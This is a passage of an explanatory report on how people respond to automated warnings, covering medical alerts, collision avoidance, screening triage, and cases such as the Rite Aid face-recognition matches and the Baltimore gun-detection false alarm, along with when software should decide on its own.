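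The researchers also found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct recommendations and those made with wrong ones. If providers had improved by following the recommendations, correct ones should have helped more than wrong ones, although there were few wrong ones to compare. Some providers said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and reconsider, which could improve decisions even if the recommendation was wrong.

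After correct recommendations appeared, providers switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. After wrong recommendations, they switched from right to wrong only twice. This fits the idea that rushed people hold on to their first answer, and suggests that advice at the end of a fast-moving case comes too late to change many minds. Advice given earlier would have to rely on incomplete information.

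### Higher stakes are not the same as less time

Emergencies usually combine a short deadline with serious consequences, but these pressures can affect people differently. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested them separately. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw advice that was right half the time, and could then change their answer.

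For some reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For others, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Participants with a time limit took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 in the other conditions, although the limit was long enough for their usual pace. The time limit made participants who saw explanations of the advice less likely to accept correct advice after answering wrongly, and less likely to keep a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Greater trust in the AI alone would not explain the result, because it would also have made them accept more correct advice.

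The threat of losing money didn't improve participants' judgement either. Under that threat, those without explanations resisted wrong advice 6% less often, and those with chatbot-written explanations 8% less often. The statistical models showed that pressure affected overall accuracy, but not that it affected either measure of reliance, so these smaller differences are uncertain.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2023 from experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the reward for getting it right, so a higher reward can reduce over-reliance. The tasks may explain the difference. People can check an AI's answer to a maze by tracing the path, but extra effort does little to reveal whether a hotel review is fake. Accuracy bonuses on a fraud desk would therefore work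 best if employees also had a reliable way to check flags.

Pressure can also change how responsible people feel. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 military cadets and officers act as drone operators, with 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, and with or without AI recommendations. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, and at 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4.

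This is some of the missing evidence that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine, though the effects were small. It doesn't show that they followed the machine more. Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on the choice to attack, that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

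### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says so that the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues in Copenhagen developed software that analyses the call and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. In a 2019 study of recorded calls, the software recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and took a median of 44 seconds compared with their 54.

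Those results show what the software could do, but a dispatcher still has to act on the alert. The team tested the alerts with dispatchers in a randomised trial published in 2021. The software analysed about 169,000 calls and flagged 5,242. For each flagged call, the system randomly showed or withheld the alert. Because the two groups differed only in whether the dispatcher saw the alert, a clear difference in their results would show the effect of the warning itself.

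The AI alerts made no clear difference to how often dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. They recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). These results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The alerts didn't significantly speed up recognition either.

The software alone had detected 85.0% of all arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts. But dispatchers recognised most of the arrests it flagged anyway, so the alerts could help with fewer than one in ten. Only 654 of the 5,242 flagged calls (12.5%) involved a confirmed arrest, so a dispatcher who had already formed a view of the call also had good reason to hesitate before changing it. The trial can't separate these explanations. Dispatchers also handled calls both with and without alerts, so what they learned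 from the alerts may have improved their work on the other calls too.

### Sepsis alerts and the patients whose doctors respond

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, develops over hours rather than seconds, but delays in giving antibiotics can be fatal. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. In a 2022 study of its use in five US hospitals, Roy Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

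When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient was less likely to die in hospital than other flagged patients. After adjustment for how ill patients were and how their illness had appeared, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, or nearly a fifth in relative terms. In a companion paper, Katharine Henry and colleagues reported that patients with promptly confirmed alerts had their first antibiotics ordered almost two hours sooner.

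Every patient in the mortality analysis had an alert, so the study compares patients whose clinicians confirmed it quickly with patients whose clinicians didn't. The two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while 400 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. If clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, 12.5% of the patients with quick confirmation will die, compared with 16.7% of the others. The gap is about 4 points even though neither the alert nor the quick response saved anyone.

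Statistical adjustment can remove such a gap only if the records show which patients were confusing, and it can't correct for unrecorded factors such as a nurse's suspicion or an overstretched ward. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The TREWS results are therefore good evidence that prompt confirmation is associated with better survival, but not that the alerts improved survival.

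A later trial, published by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues in December 2024, compared electronic sepsis alerts with no alerts on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. All wards began without alerts and switched them on at different times, in a random order. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, eventually gives every ward the alerts while still providing a comparison, but researchers have to adjust for changes over time because most of the data with alerts come from later months.

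Among about 60,000 patients, sepsis alerts reduced the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by about 15%. The alerts came from a score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, without machine learning. The result supports sepsis warnings in general, but it doesn't show that a more complex classifier would save more lives than a simple rule.

### ECG and stroke alerts

The strongest result for an AI warning comes from a randomised trial in Taiwan by Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024), with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, physicians received the software's report and a warning message if the risk was high.

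Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about one fewer death per 140 patients. The confidence interval for the relative reduction in the rate of death was 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Those patients also received more intensive care.

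Because the trial assigned warnings at random, it can show that the whole package of software, messages and extra care reduced deaths, but not which part of that care saved lives. Physicians had time to examine the patient and order further tests after the message arrived, so the trial didn't test split-second decisions.

Two other trials measured time to treatment directly. ARISE, a Taiwanese trial published in 2024, used AI to read ECGs and detect a type of heart attack that requires doctors to reopen a blocked artery urgently. Among patients who came through the emergency department, the median time from arrival to that procedure was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without them. In a 2023 stepped-wedge trial at four Houston-area hospitals, Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that checks scans for blocked brain arteries and alerts the stroke team on their phones.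 The software shortened the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. The stroke trial had only 243 patients, too few to show a modest effect on survival.

The Copenhagen software alerted dispatchers who were already listening to the call and usually recognised the cardiac arrest without help. The stroke software could alert specialists before they had opened the scan, and they could then check the image themselves. On a fraud desk, a flag might similarly save more time if it sent a suspicious call straight to a specialist than if it appeared on the screen of an employee already questioning the caller.

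## When is it better to let the warning decide?

When a system detects a problem, it can warn a person or act on its own. A car that detects a stopped vehicle ahead can sound a chime or apply the brakes. Prescribing software that finds a dangerous interaction between two drugs can show a message or refuse the order. Researchers have studied both approaches in several fields, and neither is better everywhere.

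### What a person's decision is worth

Asking a person pays off if the harm they prevent by rejecting wrong warnings exceeds the cost of their time and the harm they allow by rejecting right warnings or acting too late. Let q be the PPV, a the share of correct warnings that the person acts on in time, and w the share of wrong warnings that they act on. As before, M is the loss from a miss, A the loss from acting on a false alarm, and r the cost of the person's review. Letting the warning decide then costs less if

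(1 − q) × (1 − w) × A < r + q × (1 − a) × M.

The left side is the harm from needless actions that a person would have prevented. It is small if most warnings are right, or if the action is mild and easy to undo. It is also small if the person knows nothing that the detector doesn't, because they have little basis for telling which warnings are wrong. The right side grows when time is short, because people act too late on more of the correct warnings. The formula leaves out any legal limits on automated decisions.

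For the fallible reviewers in the earlier fraud example (a = 0.8, w = 0.1), this gives the same limit as before. The software should hang up only if a flag has more than about a 24% chance of being right. Flags from the single-threshold detector have a 4.5% chance, far below that limit, so the reviewers should decide.

Letting the warning decide can become the better choice if the automatic action is milder. Suppose the software held a suspicious transfer for an hour instead of ending the call, and that this stopped fraud just as reliably but cost an honest customer 1 unit instead of 10. For the single-threshold detector, the left side would fall from 8.6 to about 0.9, while the right side would stay at 2.9. An automatic hold would then be better than a review, even though more than 95% of flags are wrong.

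### Cars that warn and cars that brake

Forward-collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle in front, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked police reports from 13 US states to equipment data for 47 million vehicles. They estimated that the warning alone reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 16%, and that the warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

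An earlier analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), estimated a larger effect for the warning than the later analysis did, with a 27% reduction compared with 50% for automatic braking. Both analyses are observational, and drivers who buy cars with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

Aukema and colleagues' method has another possible bias. They didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they estimated how much each type was on the road from the number of cars of that type that others had hit from behind. This works only if automatic braking doesn't affect a car's chance of being hit from behind, and sudden braking might well increase it. If it did so by 10%, the true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be about 44% instead of 49%, which is still far more than the warning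 achieved alone.

Aukema and colleagues found a similar but much weaker pattern when cars drifted off the road. A lane-departure warning alone had no significant effect, but crashes fell by 8% when cars also had a feature that helps steer them back into the lane.

Braking meets most of the conditions for a decisive warning. The driver has only a second or two to react, may be looking elsewhere, and rarely knows anything about the obstacle that would justify not braking. The system can also wait until the last moment, when fewer of its detections are false alarms. A needless stop usually does little damage, but it can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

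Automatic braking also avoids the cry-wolf effect, because a false alarm doesn't make the brakes respond more slowly the next time, although an annoyed driver may switch the system off. In the driving simulator study *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 drivers received advisory alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next, real emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was real. By the final alert, the two groups hardly differed.

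Large trucks are an exception to automatic braking's advantage over warnings. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers crashes at 62 carriers, where rear-end crashes were 44% less common with the warning and 41% less common with automatic braking, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than other drivers, so automatic braking would add less. But this wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the carriers' trucks, routes or drivers could also explain the result.

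The benefit of automatic action depends on what the system can detect. A follow-up study of automatic emergency braking covered 98 million vehicles, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The Brake Report's *Automatic emergency braking effectiveness increases* reports that the systems reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. They reduced crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only 9%, according to *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

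### Instructions that pilots must follow

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives both advisory and decisive warnings. A traffic advisory tells the pilots that another aircraft is near, so that they can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells them what to do, such as climb, descend or level off. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, explains that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. This makes the resolution advisory a decisive warning, although a person usually carries it out.

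This rule exists mainly because TCAS can issue coordinated instructions to two aircraft, one to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who overrides the instruction may fly towards the other aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a TCAS instruction to descend, while the other had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their TCAS instruction was to climb.

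Pilots still often fail to comply. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, checked radar data from nine million flight hours. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories, and that in 58% of cases they ignored the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, gives the share flown in the opposite direction as 34%.

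These figures understate pilots' compliance because they come from a check only eight seconds after the advisory. The full report, Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), explains that pilots should react within five seconds. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who takes the full five seconds narrowly misses the check. An aircraft that was already climbing needs even longer, and some of the apparent opposite responses may have come from pilots who were still reversing direction.

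Compliance was better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, according to FlightGlobal. The report didn't investigate why, but it found that aircraft passed each other at a greater vertical distance when pilots followed the advisory.

TCAS shows that people don't always obey a warning, even when a rule requires it. In the formula, a may be well below 1 for a mandatory warning, so much of the rule's intended benefit is lost. One remedy is to automate more of the response. Airbus describes a function that uses the autopilot and flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, to help crews follow resolution advisories.

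However, more automation doesn't necessarily improve every manoeuvre. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots fully complied in 68% of test runs. An automatic version of the advisories raised that rate but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through another aircraft's altitude.

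### Blocking a prescription

Doctors override many drug alerts, so hospitals may want to make them impossible to dismiss. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" on 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. It blocked orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians had only limited ways to bypass it.

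After 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group, clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the usual-practice group. But the trial ended early because four patients in the hard-stop group had their treatment delayed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

Per 100 alerts, the hard stop changed about 44 more orders and was followed by about two delays, or one delay for every 21 changed orders. If a delay were as harmful as a serious bleed, the hard stop would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least one such bleed for every 21 orders it changed. The trial was too small to measure the risk of these bleeds. The ratio is also rough because it is based on only four delays, and it would be worse if other delays went unnoticed.

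The trial didn't compare the hard stop with an alert that doctors could dismiss. In another trial published the same year, Strom's team tested a gentler design, a customised alert about taking warfarin with certain painkillers that clinicians had to respond to. Clinicians made the desired change after 25% of these alerts and 28% of ordinary passive ones, so requiring a response had no apparent benefit over a passive message for that drug combination.

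Drug alerts also show why PPV can mislead when software acts by itself. The software may be right every time it warns that a patient would receive both drugs, but the combination may still be the best choice for a particular patient if no other antibiotic is suitable and the doctor can monitor the patient's blood. For a decisive warning, q should be the share of warnings for which the automatic action is right, which may be much lower than the share for which the detection is correct.

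A hard stop is easier to justify for an order that would be wrong for almost every patient, such as a dose far above any safe limit. Where exceptions exist and delay is dangerous, doctors need a quick way to override it. A pharmacist who could release an order within minutes would reduce the harm from delays, but at night this would work only if a pharmacist were on duty.

### Hiding the bags that look safe

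Software can also clear the cases it judges harmless and leave the rest to people. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) included this option in an experiment on subway baggage screening. Graduate students had nine seconds to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in each X-ray image. A binary alarm marked each image "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". In the automated version, the software hid the "Safe" images, so students checked only the ones marked "Danger".

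Each student used all three versions at one reliability level (70%, 80% or 90%). Forbidden items appeared in 30% of images. The table shows sensitivity (d′) for the system alone and for students with the binary alarm, and what the automated version was set to hide. The students' d′ values are approximate because Zhou reports their results as percentage gains over the system.

| Reliability | System alone | Students with binary alarm | Images hidden, per 100 | Forbidden items among them |
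|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 58 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 62 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 66 | 3 |

Students did about as well with the graded alarm as with the binary one at 70% and 80% accuracy. At 90%, they reached a d′ of only 1.87 with the graded alarm and would have done better by accepting the system's verdicts. Zhou suggests that extra categories add confusion when a system is already accurate.

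Students had the least faith in the automated version at 70% and 80% reliability, and rated it highest on every measure of trust at 90%. Only the difference in perceived reliability at 90% was statistically significant.

Zhou concludes that a binary alarm or an automated decision is better when the system is highly reliable. The experiment can't support the claim about automated decisions, because Zhou measured only students' trust in the automated version, not their accuracy with it. At 90% reliability, software that hides the images it labels "Safe" would hide three of the 30 forbidden items, so even a perfect screener would miss those three. If students with the binary alarm missed dangerous bags at the same rate as they wrongly flagged harmless ones, a d′ of 2.8 would mean about 2.3 missed items. Hiding the "Safe" images would therefore eliminate two-thirds of the inspections but probably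 wouldn't improve detection.

All these results come from only 18 people, six at each reliability level. Zhou recruited 21 and excluded one for being less accurate than the system, which makes people look slightly better in comparison with it. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other two. The abstract on the publisher's page for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports a significant overall difference between binary and graded alarms, but the full paper doesn't. The drop in performance with the graded alarm therefore needs confirmation, especially since the Berlin students benefited from graded alarms.

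Forbidden items are also much rarer at a real checkpoint. Suppose 1 bag in 1,000 contained one and the system kept the error rates from the 90% condition. Of 100,000 bags, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. It would hide the remaining 90,000 or so, including 10 dangerous ones. The detector could therefore be far too unreliable to justify an automatic arrest after every flag but accurate enough to clear bags automatically, if the operator accepted missing one dangerous bag in ten. Few security agencies would accept that, particularly as attackers could learn which items the software misses.

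### Clearing most mammograms and questioning a few

PRAIM, a German breast screening project, tested a system that treats clear and doubtful cases differently on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. If either finds them suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests.

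The AI system labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" and left a large middle group without a label. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it could show an alert, which the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist read the images first, and the alert appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Like the procedures that ask for a person's own answer first, this keeps the AI's suspicion from influencing the initial reading.

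The table follows the alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI-supported software.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. At least 9% of the alerts shown were correct, since 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

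If every alert had led automatically to a recall, about 1,700 more women would have come back for tests, raising total recalls by about 15%. Radiologists prevented those recalls but missed an unknown number of cancers by doing so. This case meets two conditions for an advisory warning, since most of the alerts were probably wrong and a radiologist had time to look again. A recall can also cause anxiety and an unnecessary biopsy, which a later all-clear can't undo.

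After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar. The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some preferred it for examinations labelled "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. AI support as a whole was associated with better detection, but the study wasn't a randomised trial and can't isolate the effect of the late alert.

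The "normal" label is closer to a decisive clearance. Radiologists still read examinations with this label, but for a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for unlabelled ones. In the AI-supported group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or about one per 7,700. In the comparison group, radiologists worked without the AI software and found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had also assessed as normal, or about one per 4,300.

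At the comparison group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI-supported group instead of 20. This difference isn't adjusted for how they chose their software. It could be due to chance, or the label could have made them less thorough.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every "normal" examination without a radiologist. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. This is the strongest case here for letting software decide, because the cleared examinations contained so few known cancers. But a woman the software wrongly cleared might wait two years for her next mammogram, and the study couldn't count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

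Automatic clearance would also need regular checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to recalibrate the threshold. If software were clearing patients by itself, such a shift could lead to missed cancers before anyone noticed.

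### Who is better alone?

A person can improve on the detector only by rejecting its mistakes more often than its right answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g, to compare different tasks.

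On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they do when they respond to a warning. The comparison with the better performer is slightly too strict, because that performer was picked after the results were known and may have done well partly by luck.

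The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
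|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI mistakes to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People judging hotel reviews did barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

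These findings favour a decisive warning when the detector is clearly better than the people who would check it. However, average accuracy counts all mistakes equally unless researchers weight them by severity. An AI that is right more often than a doctor could still do more harm if its mistakes were worse. Laboratory participants also tend to judge the same material as the AI, whereas a fraud-desk employee can ring the customer and get information the voice detector didn't have. To decide whether the desk needs people, its manager should therefore compare the detector with an employee who can make that call.

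People may also improve if they learn how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates are compatible with no difference.

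The contrast was sharper in experiments that also showed participants explanations of the AI's answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else that differed between them could explain the contrast. The finding still matters for a desk choosing between the two kinds of warning. Its employees may look worse than the detector only because nobody has told them which callers were honest.

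## When does an advisory warning decide in practice, and what does the law say?

A warning is advisory on paper if staff may disregard it, but it decides the outcome in practice if they almost never do. Staff then act on nearly every warning, right or wrong, so a and w are both close to 1 in the formula for what a person's decision is worth. On the fraud desk, each flag would then cost a review fee of 2 and end in a hang-up that the software could have made by itself. Automation bias can cause this, but so can the way an organisation sets up the work.

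### How advice becomes a decision

Staff can't usefully disagree with a flag if they lack the time to check it or the authority to act on their doubts. They may also have good personal reasons to go along with it. Suppose an employee's penalty is 100 for letting a flagged fraud through but only 1 for a needless hang-up, because few customers complain. With a PPV of 4.5%, the employee's average penalty is about 4.5 for carrying on and about 1 for hanging up, so they will hang up on every flagged caller, even though carrying on would cost the bank less.

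Polish job centres used software that seems to have decided in practice, even though caseworkers could change its results. From 2014, it sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that caseworkers changed the result in fewer than 1 case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that software is deciding, since staff should rarely overrule software that is rarely wrong.

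Missing information can have the same effect as missing authority, because an employee who sees only the word "match" can't tell how doubtful it is. Doubts also tend to disappear when people pass a warning on. A detector's "0.81, poor line" may become "probably a synthetic voice" in an analyst's note and "fraudster" when it reaches a branch manager. Each person shortens the message only a little, but the manager never learns that the result was uncertain.

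### Rite Aid: a match and an instruction

Rite Aid, a US drugstore chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops from at least 2012 until 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, sued the company in December 2023 and proposed a settlement that would ban it from using the technology for security or surveillance for five years. The following account is the FTC's, which it didn't have to prove at trial.

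Shop staff uploaded photographs to a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, many of which were blurred or came from security cameras. When a customer seemed to match an entry, employees received an alert by email or on their phones, according to the FTC's complaint (2023). Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

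A face-recognition match means only that two images were similar enough to pass a threshold. According to the FTC, employees received an instruction and an alert that presented the customer as a match. The FTC's account doesn't mention a confidence score. The employees' training either left out false positives or covered them briefly. Management had less excuse, because its first vendor had expressly refused to vouch for the product's accuracy, a caveat that the alerts didn't include.

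Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its watchlist, and the size of the list probably made false alarms more common. Suppose a system wrongly matches a face with any one picture once in a million comparisons. If it compares every customer with 2,000 pictures, it will wrongly flag about 0.2% of innocent customers. With 20,000 pictures, it will wrongly flag about 2%.

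Over five days, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 Rite Aid shops from New York to Seattle. That is about seven alerts per shop, so employees in one shop might not have noticed a problem, but anyone who looked at the whole chain could have seen that most of the alerts were wrong. Rite Aid didn't track false positives. It later switched to software with a "bad match" report and required employees to use the report but, according to the FTC's press release, didn't make sure they did. CBS News reported that an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

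A confidence score on the alert might not have helped much. In a statement on the case, FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya cited research in which incorrect scores were more common for women and younger people. Employees would have needed to know how often similar alerts had been right, but Rite Aid had not kept those records.

### Baltimore County: the alert that three people cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was eating crisps with three friends after football practice. According to the lawsuit described by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, police officers arrived within 20 minutes, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon.

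The software, made by Omnilert, examines footage from existing security cameras. Omnilert's own monitoring staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before passing them to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The table shows how people described the object as the alert was passed on.

| Time | Step | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | Software flags the image | Possible gun, 90% confidence |
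| 7:04 | Omnilert's staff forward the alert | "Verified" |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three safety officials cancel the alert | Not a gun |
| 7:17 | Principal contacts the school's police officer | "Might not" be a weapon |
| 7:23 | First patrol officer arrives | "Suspicious person with a weapon" |

Most of the event times and the wording of the final report come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The 90% figure comes from the students' complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The principal's "might not" comes second-hand from UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relies on an Ars Technica report.

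The three reviewers were two school safety managers and a police sergeant, and according to the complaint they recognised the object as a bag of crisps. An automatic cancellation then went to everyone who had received the alert. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that this was 15 people, ten of them in the police department, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education.

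The cancellation reached the principal's phone, but she said she didn't notice it until after the police had cleared the grounds. She had opened a link in the text alert and enlarged the picture, and the inspector general found that someone doing this could overlook the cancellation. She then reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The officers sent to the school hadn't seen the cancellation either, although it had gone to ten of their colleagues.

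Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation, and he asks whether she had the authority to do so. The inspector general's account suggests that she more likely missed the cancellation message. Even so, she could have asked the safety office before involving the police, as the district now tells administrators to do.

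Omnilert and the schools superintendent also used "verify" in different senses. An Omnilert spokesperson said its staff had "verified" an image that closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The superintendent used the word for a later step, in which someone confirms a credible threat before the police respond. A reader who took Omnilert's "verified" in the superintendent's sense would have thought the decision had already been made.

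The 90% rating could similarly mislead anyone who read it as the chance that the police were needed. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Some of the other alerts may still have been correct, for example if a camera detected a police officer's own gun, so the figure doesn't prove the claim by the students' side that over 99% were false.

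Baltimore County Public Schools describes the alerts sent to principals as "for awareness". That makes them passive notices, at the advisory end of the scale, but anyone who receives one can phone the police, so the risk of a needless police response grows with the number of recipients. Engel puts false alerts in the county at 12 a day. If each recipient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, there would be six or seven needless police responses a year with 15 recipients per alert, and about two with five.

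The message that reached the officers no longer included the software's uncertainty, the cancellation or the principal's own doubt. The officers had a picture of Allen, but according to the lawsuit they didn't review it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

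The district's main response was more training. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, also proposes logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. These measures address the failure most directly, because dispatchers would see the cancellation even if a busy person missed a text message.

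### When a score is itself the decision

US law has no general rule on when an automated warning counts as a decision. The FTC relied on its power to act against unfair business practices, and the Baltimore students rely on constitutional rights and negligence. The EU has a general rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

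Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

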